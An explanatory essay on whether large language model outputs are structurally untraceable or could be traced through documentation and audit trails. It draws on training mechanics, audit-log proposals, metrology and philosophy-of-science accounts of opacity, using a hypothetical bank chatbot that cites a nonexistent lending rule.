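# Whether the untraceability of large language model outputs is structural or could be resolved by documentation and audit trails

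## How language models are trained, and the claim about tracing their outputs

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and organisations in finance, healthcare, law and public services use them in work that affects people's lives. When such a system gives harmful advice, the person harmed, the organisation that deployed it and perhaps a court will want to know where the advice came from. An output is traceable if someone can link it, by steps that others can check, to a stated origin, such as a document, a computation or a person's decision. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how traceable language model outputs can be, and in particular about whether better records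 from developers would remove the obstacles.

### Learning to predict the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token on the list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that uses the words "So long and thanks for" and only four candidate tokens. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

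The scores depend on the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the formula. At the start of training they are typically random, and the predictions are useless. Developers then run the network on existing text, which nobody has to label because the next token is already known, and measure the error at each position. This error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. With the probabilities above, the loss is about 0.8 if the next word was "all" and about 2.5 if it was "that".

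After each batch of text a training program changes the parameters by the following rule:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, t counts the updates, and L is the average loss over the batch. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The minus sign moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, so the procedure is called gradient descent. Working systems usually rescale the steps, but the principle is the same. The rule does not specify what any parameter should represent.

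A model with a single parameter w can illustrate the consequence. Its prediction for an input x is wx, and its loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the right answer. The slope of the loss with respect to w is then (wx − y)x. The parameter starts at 0, and η is 0.5. The two training examples are A (x = 1, y = 1) and B (x = 2, y = 0).

| Order of examples | First update | Second update | Final w |
|---|---|---|---|
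| A, then B | Slope (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, so w = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | Slope (1 − 0) × 2 = 2, so w = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B, then A | Slope (0 − 0) × 2 = 0, so w stays at 0 | Slope (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, so w = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two runs use the same examples, the same rule and the same starting point, but end with parameters of opposite sign. For the input x = 1, the first model predicts −0.5 and the second predicts 0.5. Anyone who has the data, the order, the starting value and the learning rate can recompute either result exactly and explain why the first run went negative. Example B came last, and its steep slope pushed w below zero. But nobody chose −0.5; whoever put A before B chose the order without any view about what w should be.

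The toy case exaggerates the effect of order. The total loss on A and B is lowest at w = 0.2, and with many passes and steadily shrinking steps, training in either order would settle at that value. A language model's loss has no single point like this where training always settles, so the order of the data and the starting values can leave lasting differences in the final parameters.

### Post-training and use

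This first stage, pretraining, produces a network that is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages, together called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers continue the training on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they use pairs of possible continuations of the same text, one of which a labeller, usually a person, has marked as better. The training then makes the preferred continuation more probable and the other less so. Human judgement enters directly here, as a comparison of two texts, but the labeller has no means of specifying how the network should change internally to produce the better one.

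Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, while the text it receives varies. The company running the service usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text, and the model continues the combined text. It computes probabilities for the next token, a selection procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

The selection procedure matters for tracing. A program that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives the same answer to the same text every time, but the answers tend to be generic and repetitive, so most services draw at random according to the probabilities. The program divides the scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax, and a lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises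 the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, just above the 0.25 that four equally likely words would each have. At the ordinary setting of 1, the program picks "the" in about a third of runs, and every later token then depends on that choice. Two customers who put the same question to the same model can therefore receive different advice because of a random draw.

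### What people choose and what forms without a choice

People still make many decisions when they build a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, released with the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. This unusual openness lets outsiders examine those decisions. The table lists the decisions behind a model of this kind alongside the things that no one decides.

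| Element | What settles it | Example (from Olmo 3 unless another model is named) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Developers' choice | A transformer, the standard network design for language models, with 7 or 32 billion parameters |
| Pretraining data | Developers' choice of sources, filters and proportions | 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text |
| Objective and training settings | Developers' choice | Next-token prediction; a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for the smaller model and 0.0006 for the larger |
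| Post-training examples | Choices by developers and labellers | Separate collections for instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Instructions at use | Choice of whoever runs the service | Claude Opus 4: a system prompt of about 1,700 words |
| Release | Developers' choice | Publication of the models with their whole development history |
| Parameter values | Gradient descent | 7 or 32 billion numbers |
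| Features: patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable | Form during training | Claude 3 Sonnet: patterns for deception and for geographic location |
| Circuits: groups of components that jointly carry out a piece of computation | Form during training | Many transformer models: "induction heads", which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text |

People make the choices in the upper rows at very different levels of detail. Whoever writes a system prompt picks every word. A team that assembles 5.9 trillion tokens picks sources and filtering rules, but no one could read more than a tiny fraction of the resulting text. At the batch size that Ettinger and colleagues report for the smaller model, about 4 million tokens, one pass over that text takes about 1.4 million updates, each of which can change all 7 billion parameters. The developers decided to run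 these updates and chose the settings, but they did not decide the content of any individual update.

Developers also make some choices after training candidate models. For instruction tuning of the larger reasoning model, the Olmo team trained with four candidate learning rates in parallel and evaluated the results before deciding how to proceed. They explain that the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict the best settings. Identifiable people make these decisions, but they judge finished candidates by their test performance, which is more like selecting a model than designing its parts.

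Developers also inherit choices made by others. The Olmo team, for example, adapted its tokenizer from one of OpenAI's, and such reuse is common. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of these dependencies, counts 409 upstream artifacts behind the chat version of Olmo 3, in chains up to eight steps long, and 465 behind Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. These are minimum figures, since the audit could recover only what upstream documentation disclosed. Even the chosen parts of a model therefore reflect decisions by many people, most of whom never dealt with one another and may not know how their work was used. This problem differs in kind from that of the features and circuits nobody chose, and better records could plainly reduce it.

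### The dispute

In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the Australian researcher Matthew Kelly bases his argument on the lower rows of the table. He argues that because a model's internal organisation comes from gradient descent and not from a designer's intention, no one can trace its outputs to an accountable source, as they can with conventional software or human reasoners. An accountable source is a person or institution that others can ask to justify an output and can hold to the answer. Kelly writes that this untraceability is "not a contingent limitation that better documentation or audit trails could resolve" but a structural feature of how the systems produce outputs.

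The paper is a May 2026 preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed when Kelly posted it, though he had submitted it to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. It is mainly about what kind of thing a language model is, and the sentence about audit trails is a small part of it. Kelly accepts that people design the architecture and that researchers can partly trace the mechanisms inside. His claim is about where outputs come from. Cheng (2026) defends a separate claim in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, that no set of readable rules could capture what makes these models useful.

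The opposing view is based on the upper rows. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018), a peer-reviewed article, argues that when a computer system is inscrutable, the people who control it have allowed it to be. Someone decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and must have had reasons, good or bad, for thinking so. Policy should therefore require these people to disclose their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for judging the system adequate, but need not demand an explanation of each thing the system does. Kroll was writing about software in general, including machine learning, before language models were close to their present size or range of uses. His point about fitness for purpose still applies to them because somebody approves each release. Kelly and Kroll disagree about whether approving a model as a whole can make up for the absence of any decision about its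 parts.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a tamper-evident log, covering everything from training data to daily operation, from which an organisation could reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. In one of their hypothetical examples, a customer follows a bank chatbot's mortgage guidance and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended product was unsuitable for someone with that income and risk profile. With a proper log, the bank can establish which version of the model was running, under which instructions and sampling settings, and who had approved it. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why the customer received this advice, and that audit trails alone do not provide causal explanation.

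The answer matters for regulation. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk AI systems so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended. If inscrutability is a choice, as Kroll holds, then duties to keep and disclose records are a remedy, and a bank that cannot account for its chatbot's advice has failed to do something it could have done. If Kelly is right, these duties are at most part of a remedy. The bank could comply with all of them and still be unable to identify anyone whose decision the advice expressed. The law would then have to protect the customer in another way, such as restricting what the chatbot may advise on or making the bank liable for bad advice whether or not anyone can explain it.

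## What it means to trace an output

Whether better records would help the bank's customer depends on what the customer wants to trace the output to. An output may be traceable to one origin but not another, and writers on language models use "traceable" for at least six different relations.

Suppose the chatbot in Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage example had also given a reason for its advice. A self-employed customer, whose income varies from year to year, asks which mortgage would suit him. The chatbot recommends a large loan with an interest rate that is low for two years and much higher afterwards. It adds that rule 7.4 of the national lending code lets the bank treat his best year as his regular income. The code contains no such rule. The customer takes the loan, falls behind when the rate rises, and complains. The table lists what the bank's investigator could look for.

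| Origin | Question | What a successful trace would give the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The run that produced the output | Which system wrote this, and from what input? | The model version, the system prompt, the conversation, any documents the assistant looked up, the sampling settings and the random draws |
| The training data that influenced it | Which texts made the model more likely to write this? | Passages ranked by estimated influence, such as forum posts about numbered lending rules |
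| The internal computation | Which features and circuits produced it? | A tested causal account, for example that features for regulatory language led to a rule number without any stored knowledge of a rule |
| The evidence that would justify it | Is there good reason to believe it? | The lending code, which has no rule 7.4, and the customer's accounts, which show that he could not afford the loan |
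| A design decision or requirement | Did anyone intend this behaviour, and why? | An instruction to support every recommendation with a rule, and no requirement to check the rule against the code |
| The people who must answer for it | Who owes the customer an explanation or a remedy? | The bank, the officer who approved the assistant for mortgage guidance, and the officer's grounds for approving it |

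A record of the run needs more than the name of the model. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists the source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration (what the system can look up, and how), tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. The others can change while the source code stays the same. A label such as "mortgage assistant, current version" may refer to one system in March and another in April. A digest, a short code computed from a file's contents, avoids this problem because it changes whenever the contents do. Azarang describes a case in which a company's release process approved an AI system based on fourteen evidence records, all with an empty identity field. The one identifier that survived was the same for two different releases, so the records could not show which system they described, and none of the process's checks caught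 the gap. The cause was a wiring error that the developers repaired within the week, so this failure to trace a run was contingent.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, defines traceability as the ability to link source data to generated outputs, which is the usual meaning for training data. It points out that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default, so researchers have to estimate which passages influenced an output. These estimates concern only causes, and a forum post may have made "rule 7.4" more probable even if nothing in the post was true.

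Tracing a claim to its evidence means looking for something that supports it. If the search finds nothing, as with rule 7.4, that counts against the advice, whereas failing to find the training text that influenced the advice would count neither for nor against it. Azarang makes a similar distinction for decisions to release software. He uses "provenance" for where a thing came from, "traceability" for how things relate to one another, and "justifiability" for whether the evidence available at the time was good enough for the release. Of the three, only an inquiry into justifiability can lead to refusing a release.

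Tracing an output can also mean finding the people who must answer for it. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, describe accountability as apportioning responsibility for an event and determining who owes an explanation for it, and to whom. People and organisations may have to answer for machines under their control as well as for their own acts. Depending on the circumstances, they may owe the explanation to users, other companies, regulators or courts. But identifying someone is not enough. In slides for a 2020 seminar, *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Kroll warns of "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people whose only real function is to take the blame when an automated system fails. If the bank's records led to a junior employee who nominally supervised thousands of chats a day, the investigator would have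 found someone to blame, but that person could not justify the advice.

### Definitions from measurement, software engineering and governance

Metrology, the science of measurement, has the strictest definition of traceability. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in its entry *Metrological traceability*, calls a measurement result traceable if a documented, unbroken series of calibrations links it to a stated reference. Each calibration adds to the uncertainty of the result.

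The measurement of capacitance, a component's capacity to store electric charge, is a good example of such a chain. *Good practice guide on the graphene-based AC-QHE realization of the farad* (Callegaro, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) explains how a laboratory can tie it to constants of nature. When a sheet of graphene is very cold and in a strong magnetic field, the voltage across it divided by the current along it settles at a fixed value, typically half of h/e², where h is the Planck constant and e is the elementary charge, the size of the charge on an electron. The International System of Units has fixed both constants exactly since 2019, which makes h/e² about 25,812.807 ohms, so the sheet serves as a resistor of known value. The laboratory then compares a capacitor with this resistor in a circuit called an impedance bridge and calculates the capacitance from the resistance and the frequency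 of the current. The capacitor can then be used to calibrate commercial meters. An engineer using one of these meters can follow the comparisons back to the two constants and calculate how much uncertainty each comparison added.

A claim of traceability in this sense must name the reference at the end of the chain. The JCGM recommends the full term "metrological traceability" wherever confusion is possible, because "traceability" alone can also mean the history of a sample, document or instrument. It adds that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose. Of the six relations, the link to evidence is closest to this definition, since a calibration chain gives grounds for trusting a result. A language model's basic operation has no counterpart to calibration, because no step compares "rule 7.4" with the lending code unless a developer adds one.

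Software engineers use "traceability" mainly for links between the parts of a system and the reasons for having them. *Model traceability* (Aizenbud-Reshef, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) quotes two definitions from the standard glossary of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The first is the degree to which people can establish a relationship between products of development, such as a requirement and the design meant to meet it. The second is the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) defined requirements traceability as the ability to follow the life of a requirement in both directions, from its origins through development to use and back. NASA's *SWE-052* requires managers of the agency's more critical software projects to maintain such two-way links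 between requirements, hazards, design components, code and tests.

If the bank had used a conventional affordability calculator, the investigator could have traced the wrong figure to the line of code that computed it, and from there to the design and the requirement behind it. With the assistant, she can trace the system prompt and the acceptance tests to requirements, but not an individual parameter, because nobody specified what it was for.

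Aizenbud-Reshef and colleagues also distinguish imposed relationships from inferred ones. An imposed relationship exists because someone declares it, as when a tester links a test to the requirement it verifies. An inferred relationship exists because the items satisfy some rule, as when one piece of code calls another, and anyone can discover it later. In a language model, which text the assistant received, which passages influenced it and which circuits were active are matters of fact, even if they are hard to recover. But a link to a design decision exists only if someone made that decision, so later investigation cannot find one if nobody did.

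In practice, conventional software often falls short of full traceability. Aizenbud-Reshef and colleagues reported in 2006 that traceability was not widespread, mainly because creating and updating the links by hand was expensive. The people who did this work often did not benefit from it. When a requirement changed, someone had to recheck every link to it, or the links became outdated.

Kroll's own definition, in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), is broader than either of these. For Kroll, traceability means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. He connects records of how a system was built and operated to the goals of governance, and he gives weight to what people understood about the mechanism and how they reached their decisions. He distilled this definition from AI principles and policy documents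 from around the world. Under a typical principle, the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, those who develop or operate AI systems should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that others can analyse a system's outputs and get answers to their inquiries.

This breadth suits an investigator, who will usually want to connect the faulty advice with the reasons for deploying the system. But success with one part may be mistaken for success with all of them. Kroll's 2020 slides separate the parts more carefully, dividing accountability into keeping records that support outcomes, tying actions to consequences for people, and matching political, social and legal expectations. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treats traceability and comprehensibility as a single dimension, on the grounds that both depend on an organisation knowing what its system does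 and being able to explain it. The two are better kept apart, because the study's participants reported different problems. One said that staff copied AI-generated content into their work without recording its origin, while another worried about losing sight of a system's architecture as AI-generated parts accumulated. A register of AI-generated content would solve the first problem but do little for the second.

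### How the relations come apart

Suppose that the bank's log is perfect. The investigator loads the same version of the model with the same prompt, settings and random draws, and the assistant produces rule 7.4 again, word for word. She now knows that the customer did not forge the conversation. She can also delete the instruction to cite a rule, and if the made-up rule disappears, she has learned that it depended on that instruction. But she may still not know why the model produced a made-up rule instead of a reply that it could not cite one. The explanation is in the model's parameters, and the log only identifies which parameters were in use.

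She may know who is responsible even if she never finds out how the model produced the output. Singh and colleagues point out that accountability need not involve exploring a technology's inner workings. When the law requires transparency, it usually requires information about the organisations involved, what a system does in general terms, and its risks. The bank could compensate the customer and withdraw the assistant without anyone examining the model's circuits.

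Even a complete account of the mechanism would not make an invented rule real. Evidence can also support an output without having helped produce it. If the model had guessed a rule number and happened to be right, anyone could look up the rule and confirm the advice, although the text of the rule had played no part in producing it. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the source it cites. Influence alone is no better evidence of support, since the most influential passage in the training data might be a genuine rule about business loans or a scene in a novel.

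An investigator who finds a design decision can often find the person answerable for it, because organisations record who approved what. But the instruction to cite a rule might have come with a template from a software supplier that has since closed. The investigator would then find the decision and the reason for it, but nobody at the supplier to question. The bank would have to answer for using the template.

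However, the relations partly depend on one another. Studying the computation behind rule 7.4 requires knowing which model ran and on what input, and estimating training influence requires both the model and its training data. A missing record of the run can therefore block other inquiries, though even a complete record does not guarantee that they will succeed.

### What Kelly's "accountable source" covers

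Kelly's phrase combines three of the six relations, the links to a design decision, to evidence and to answerable people. When he contrasts designed systems with trained ones, the source is a set of decisions. He concedes that large programs routinely confound their designers, but the decisions behind a designed system's internal organisation exist somewhere and, in his words, "constitute an accountable source to which behaviour can be traced". He also describes human institutions that assess, credential and trust outputs by tracing them to accountable sources, which suggests that these sources are people or organisations with the standing to vouch for a claim. When he compares language models with human reasoners, he writes that the humans' claims have traceable relationships to the evidence or reasoning behind them.

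The comparison with human reasoners cannot depend on design decisions, because nobody designed the human brain. If a human mortgage adviser had cited rule 7.4, her manager could have asked where she had read it, and she would have faced consequences if she had no good answer. She is accountable because she can give reasons and because her position lets others demand them.

Each of the three links therefore needs its own argument. Nobody specified how the assistant's features should form, which is a good reason to doubt that a design decision lies behind the content of rule 7.4. An output could still have a checkable link to evidence, because a developer could have the assistant retrieve and quote the lending code without changing how the model's parameters were formed. The bank may also still have to answer for the advice, since it chose to offer the assistant to its customers.

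Kelly could reply that he claims only that people cannot trace these outputs the way they can trace those of designed systems or human reasoners. A bank that is answerable for deploying an assistant has not vouched for each sentence the assistant produces, as an adviser vouches for her own advice. This is a fair reply, but Kelly would be conceding that someone is answerable, which leaves a narrower dispute about what they are answerable for. His remark about documentation and audit trails is most plausible for design decisions, because no record can restore a choice that nobody made, and least plausible for the run, which a good log can capture. His conclusion therefore depends on showing that the other links cannot make up for the missing design decisions.

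## What makes a limitation structural

A limitation on tracing is structural if it follows from how a class of systems works and would remain even if every record were complete. Kelly seems to mean something close to this when he attributes untraceability to how language models produce outputs. A limitation is contingent if better records, tools, access or effort could remove it without changing the kind of system involved. The empty identity fields in Azarang's release records were a contingent limitation, since developers fixed the wiring and kept the system.

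Both definitions depend on what people could or could not do, and "could not" can be meant more or less strictly. Someone who says that nobody can trace an output may mean any of the four claims in the table.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No observer could make the trace | Linking a parameter to the requirement it was meant to satisfy, when no such requirement exists | A successful trace by any observer, however powerful |
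| No human could make it, given human memory, speed and lifespan | Working through by hand the billions of multiplications behind one answer | A person or team who does it |
| Nobody could make it while the system stays in its class | Finding the line of code that states a lending rule, in a system that learned about lending from text | A system of the same class that allows it |
| Someone could make it, but at very great cost | Retraining a large model without one forum post, to see whether "rule 7.4" disappears | A cheap method |

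A claim about observers concerns one system and the different people who might examine it, while a claim about a class concerns different systems, so it has no content until someone describes which systems belong to the class.

Whether a trace is possible also depends on the evidence the observer has. In the one-parameter model from the first section, training on example B and then on example A gives a final value of 0.5, and so does training on A alone. Someone who has only the final parameter cannot tell whether B was part of the training, however intelligent they are. With a one-line log of the training, anyone could look it up.

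### The complete-record test

A thought experiment can remove such cases from the dispute. Suppose people had recorded everything about a model's training and use, including every document, batch, random draw, parameter value, instruction and approval, with the reasons anyone gave at the time. A limitation is structural if it would remain even with this record, and contingent if the record would have supplied the missing link. How close developers can come to such a record is a separate, practical question. The imagined record contains events and states but no finished explanation of the model's computations, because including one would assume that the difficulty had already been solved.

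The test has a limit. A trace can be missing because no record exists, because nobody can understand the record, or because what someone is looking for never existed. The investigator of the mortgage complaint could face all three problems. The bank may never have logged the sampling settings. She may have every number the model computed and not know what they mean. Or she may search the bank's files for a decision to cite rule 7.4 and find none because nobody made one.

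Complete records remove only the first obstacle and leave the other two. A better method of analysis might make the numbers intelligible, which would show that this limitation was contingent, but no method can find a decision that nobody made. A structural limitation must therefore remain when the records are complete, but a limitation that remains is not necessarily structural. That also depends on whether an ideal reader of the complete record would find the link.

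Even if no decision was made, a complete record would help by showing that. With ordinary files, the investigator cannot tell whether no decision was made or the document recording it is missing.

### Opacity to whom, and when

Philosophers of science have studied unintelligible processes as cases of "opacity", mostly in computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know at that time all of the process's epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

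Ordinary opacity is thus relative to a person and a date. The assistant may be opaque to the investigator on Monday and less so on Friday, when the log arrives. The definition of essential opacity includes no date, because the obstacle is the kind of agent X is. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, since no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand so many fast and complex steps.

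But even this kind of opacity depends on the available methods. Humphreys also writes that if mathematicians found exact formulas for equations that now require simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, even though human nature would not have changed. The impossibility must therefore have concerned humans using current mathematics, which is a weaker claim than "essential" suggests.

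In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never specifies which elements of a process are relevant. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at a given date, a scientist can know them and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single arithmetic additions, a human cannot know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters.

Beisbart also describes a "super-scientist", Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked each one. Human limits on reading the record do not apply to her. Yet she may not grasp that a variable exceeded 1 at one step because of the values of three variables at the step before. Her knowledge also does not let her say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently. Similarly, an investigator could have every number behind rule 7.4 without knowing which of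 them mattered.

Beisbart treats opacity as the difficulty people have in knowing and understanding why a method produces its outcomes, a difficulty that comes in degrees. San Pedro also defends a graded notion of opacity in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. On this view, a record can make a system less opaque without making it transparent.

Beisbart gives the example of HadCM3, a British climate model that projected a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. One could try to explain this figure by tracing the electronics, the computations or the simulated climate. Humans cannot trace the first two, but they can know the simulated starting conditions, the equations for the atmosphere and ocean, and the evidence that the program solves those equations well enough. Even so, they would struggle to infer how the projection would change if the model treated clouds differently.

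The investigator can't explain the mortgage assistant even in the way the climate model can be explained. Nobody wrote equations of lending for the assistant to solve, so she has no theory to consult in place of the computations. Researchers would have to discover a description at that level, and there may not be one.

### Which kinds of opacity better records would reduce

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning distinguishes three sources of opacity, which the philosopher John Danaher summarised in a blog post, *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), as intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Intentional opacity comes from secrecy. Google, for instance, hides the details of its ranking algorithm from competitors and people who would manipulate the rankings. The records exist, so the remedy is to disclose them, if only to an auditor acting for the public. Illiterate opacity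 arises because most people cannot read code. More records would help them only if someone also taught them to read the records or explained the contents.

Intrinsic opacity comes from a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (Burrell, quoted in Creel). Danaher thinks that neither law nor education can easily remove it, and that only redesigning the system without opaque mechanisms can deal with it. This is a claim about a class of systems. However, he also counts code that large teams have cobbled together from older code as intrinsically opaque. Good documentation would have made much of that code easier to follow, so this part of intrinsic opacity is contingent.

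Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and technical illiteracy and considers what even skilled users may fail to know. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, so Creel's use of "structural" is unrelated to the contrast between structural and contingent limitations. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data used.

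Better records help most with run transparency. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and no one could find such an error by reading the program. An investigator would need information about the hardware and the stored data from that run.

Documentation such as a diagram of a program's parts helps with structural transparency, but having the full code may not be enough. Creel reports that cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors unknown to their field by comparing the same calculation in two standard software packages. Anyone with the code already had a complete record of the faulty instructions.

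Functional transparency is the hardest kind for records to provide in machine learning, because two algorithms are involved. Developers know the training algorithm, such as gradient descent, and can document it fully, but they may not know the one the trained network follows. Creel notes that in a small enough network, someone could trace every artificial neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

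Researchers can sometimes use tools to learn things about a network that records don't show. When Google researchers generated images of what an image classifier associated with dumbbells, the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They had learned something about the network by examining it in a new way, without any new record of its training. At least some of what looks unintelligible in a trained network is therefore a contingent limitation.

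Human-written programs can also contain gaps that no record would fill. Climate modellers sometimes add a kludge, a local fix that makes the model work but has no basis in theory. A log could show who added it and when, and the programmer could explain that the model had stopped working. But neither could provide a scientific reason for the fix, because there never was one. Still, the fix can be traced to the programmer's decision to add it.

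### Size and training history

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, looks for the properties that make neural networks opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input, and training-opaque when they cannot explain how its training data led to its parameters. The two properties are independent because a program that draws random starting values could, in theory, happen to produce an exact copy of a trained network, and the copy would be just as hard to understand despite having no training history.

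Søgaard examines five properties of neural networks that other writers have blamed for opacity: their large size, their use of continuous values, their nonlinearity, their parameters' lack of assigned meaning, and their learning from small batches of data in a particular order. To test a property, he adds it to a model that people find easy to follow and checks whether they can still follow it. He also uses simple models that already have the property as evidence.

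A small decision tree is a set of nested if–then rules. It might put red cylinders and blue boxes in one category and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. The tree is nonlinear, but anyone can follow it, so nonlinearity alone does not cause opacity. Small models that sort data into clusters are also easy to follow, even though nobody assigned the clusters a meaning beforehand. But nobody could follow a decision tree with millions of nested rules. Of the five properties, only size passes the test as a cause of inference-opacity.

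Søgaard concludes that training-opacity comes instead from learning step by step, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order, as one algorithm for building decision trees does. A neural network with just two parameters is training-opaque if its developers discard the order of the batches. In naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, each parameter is an estimate computed from the whole data set, so anyone with the data can recompute a single parameter, even if the model has a billion of them.

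Better records do little to reduce inference-opacity. A developer could in theory print out every calculation behind an answer, but the printout would be far too long to understand. Søgaard recommends approximating the network with a smaller one, though this loses some accuracy. The loss may be hard to avoid, since removing 95 per cent of a million parameters still leaves 50,000.

Søgaard is more optimistic about records for training-opacity. The history of a network's training, he writes, is inaccessible without a record of it "but not in its presence". This holds for the one-parameter model, which anyone can explain once they know the order of the examples. The conclusion needs qualifying at full scale, where the record is too large for anyone to survey. A record of every parameter's value after every update in the pretraining of the smaller Olmo 3 model would contain about 10 quadrillion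 numbers, though someone could look up any one of them. Søgaard expects explaining a training history to be an "uphill battle", even with a full recording, because there is so much to summarise.

Søgaard's results complicate an argument that starts from gradient descent. Gradient descent also produces small models that people can follow, so if the investigator cannot follow the assistant's computation, the model's size is a better explanation than the way its parameters formed. Søgaard may be wrong, because he tested properties mostly one at a time and could have missed the effect of a combination. He answers that he knows of no small inference-opaque model, but admits he has no proof that size is the only cause. His test concerns whether people can understand a model, not whether anyone decided what its parameters should represent.

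He also compares networks with people, using the example of a doctor, Mary, who has by chance seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses it in another such patient, she may not know whether his eyebrows influenced her. Nobody can print out her reasoning or recover everything that shaped it. If tracing an output means finding its causes, language models compare well with people. A human adviser's account of her reasons may be wrong even when it is sincere.

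### Lost reasons, long proofs and late forecasts

Suppose the bank's affordability calculator halves all overtime pay, and the programmers who wrote this instruction have died without explaining it. Anyone who reads code can see what the instruction does, but nobody can ask the programmers why it is there. Or suppose they did write down their reasons, but the only copy burned with the bank's archive. In either case the reasons may be permanently lost, but the limitation is contingent rather than structural, because a complete record would have contained them.

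The record of a computer proof survives but is too long to read. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken's proof relied on a computer to check a property of more than a thousand configurations. As Beisbart recounts, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable because mathematicians could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration with a computer's help. Both accepted that the proof was long, but they disagreed about which methods of checking should count.

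Creel adds that speed is not the obstacle in such cases. Even a simple calculation runs too fast for a person to watch, but they can understand it afterwards from the code and the log. A log is less help when a program is very long, because reading every step could take more than a lifetime. Another program could check the steps, but the person would then have to trust that program.

Weather forecasting has a time limit because a forecast is useful only if it arrives before the weather it predicts. Humphreys points out that a weather model would be useless for prediction if simulating it took a million years. That would be so even if every step were possible and every intermediate result were on file. A faster computer could solve the problem, so the limitation is practical rather than structural, even though nobody today could get a forecast from the model. Investigations have deadlines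 as well. If explaining rule 7.4 took ten years, the customer would have lost his home long before the bank could tell him why.

### Why "in principle" needs an observer and a method

People often settle cases like these by saying that something is possible in principle. Humphreys criticises one such claim, that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers. This is true only of an imaginary person with unlimited time and perfect accuracy. He accepts that such idealisations can be useful for showing that some knowledge is beyond any agent, but insists that only some suit a given purpose. He also says that humans cannot in principle see atoms, which is true of the naked eye, but scientists can make images of atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope.

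A claim that nobody can trace an output in principle therefore needs to specify who is tracing it, what evidence and methods they have, any time limit, and what kind of origin they are looking for. It is very likely true that no person could work out by hand, from the parameters alone, why the assistant cited rule 7.4. But that gives little support to the much stronger claim that no team could ever find out, even with a complete record and any instruments. If the origin sought is a design decision that nobody made, no observer could find it.

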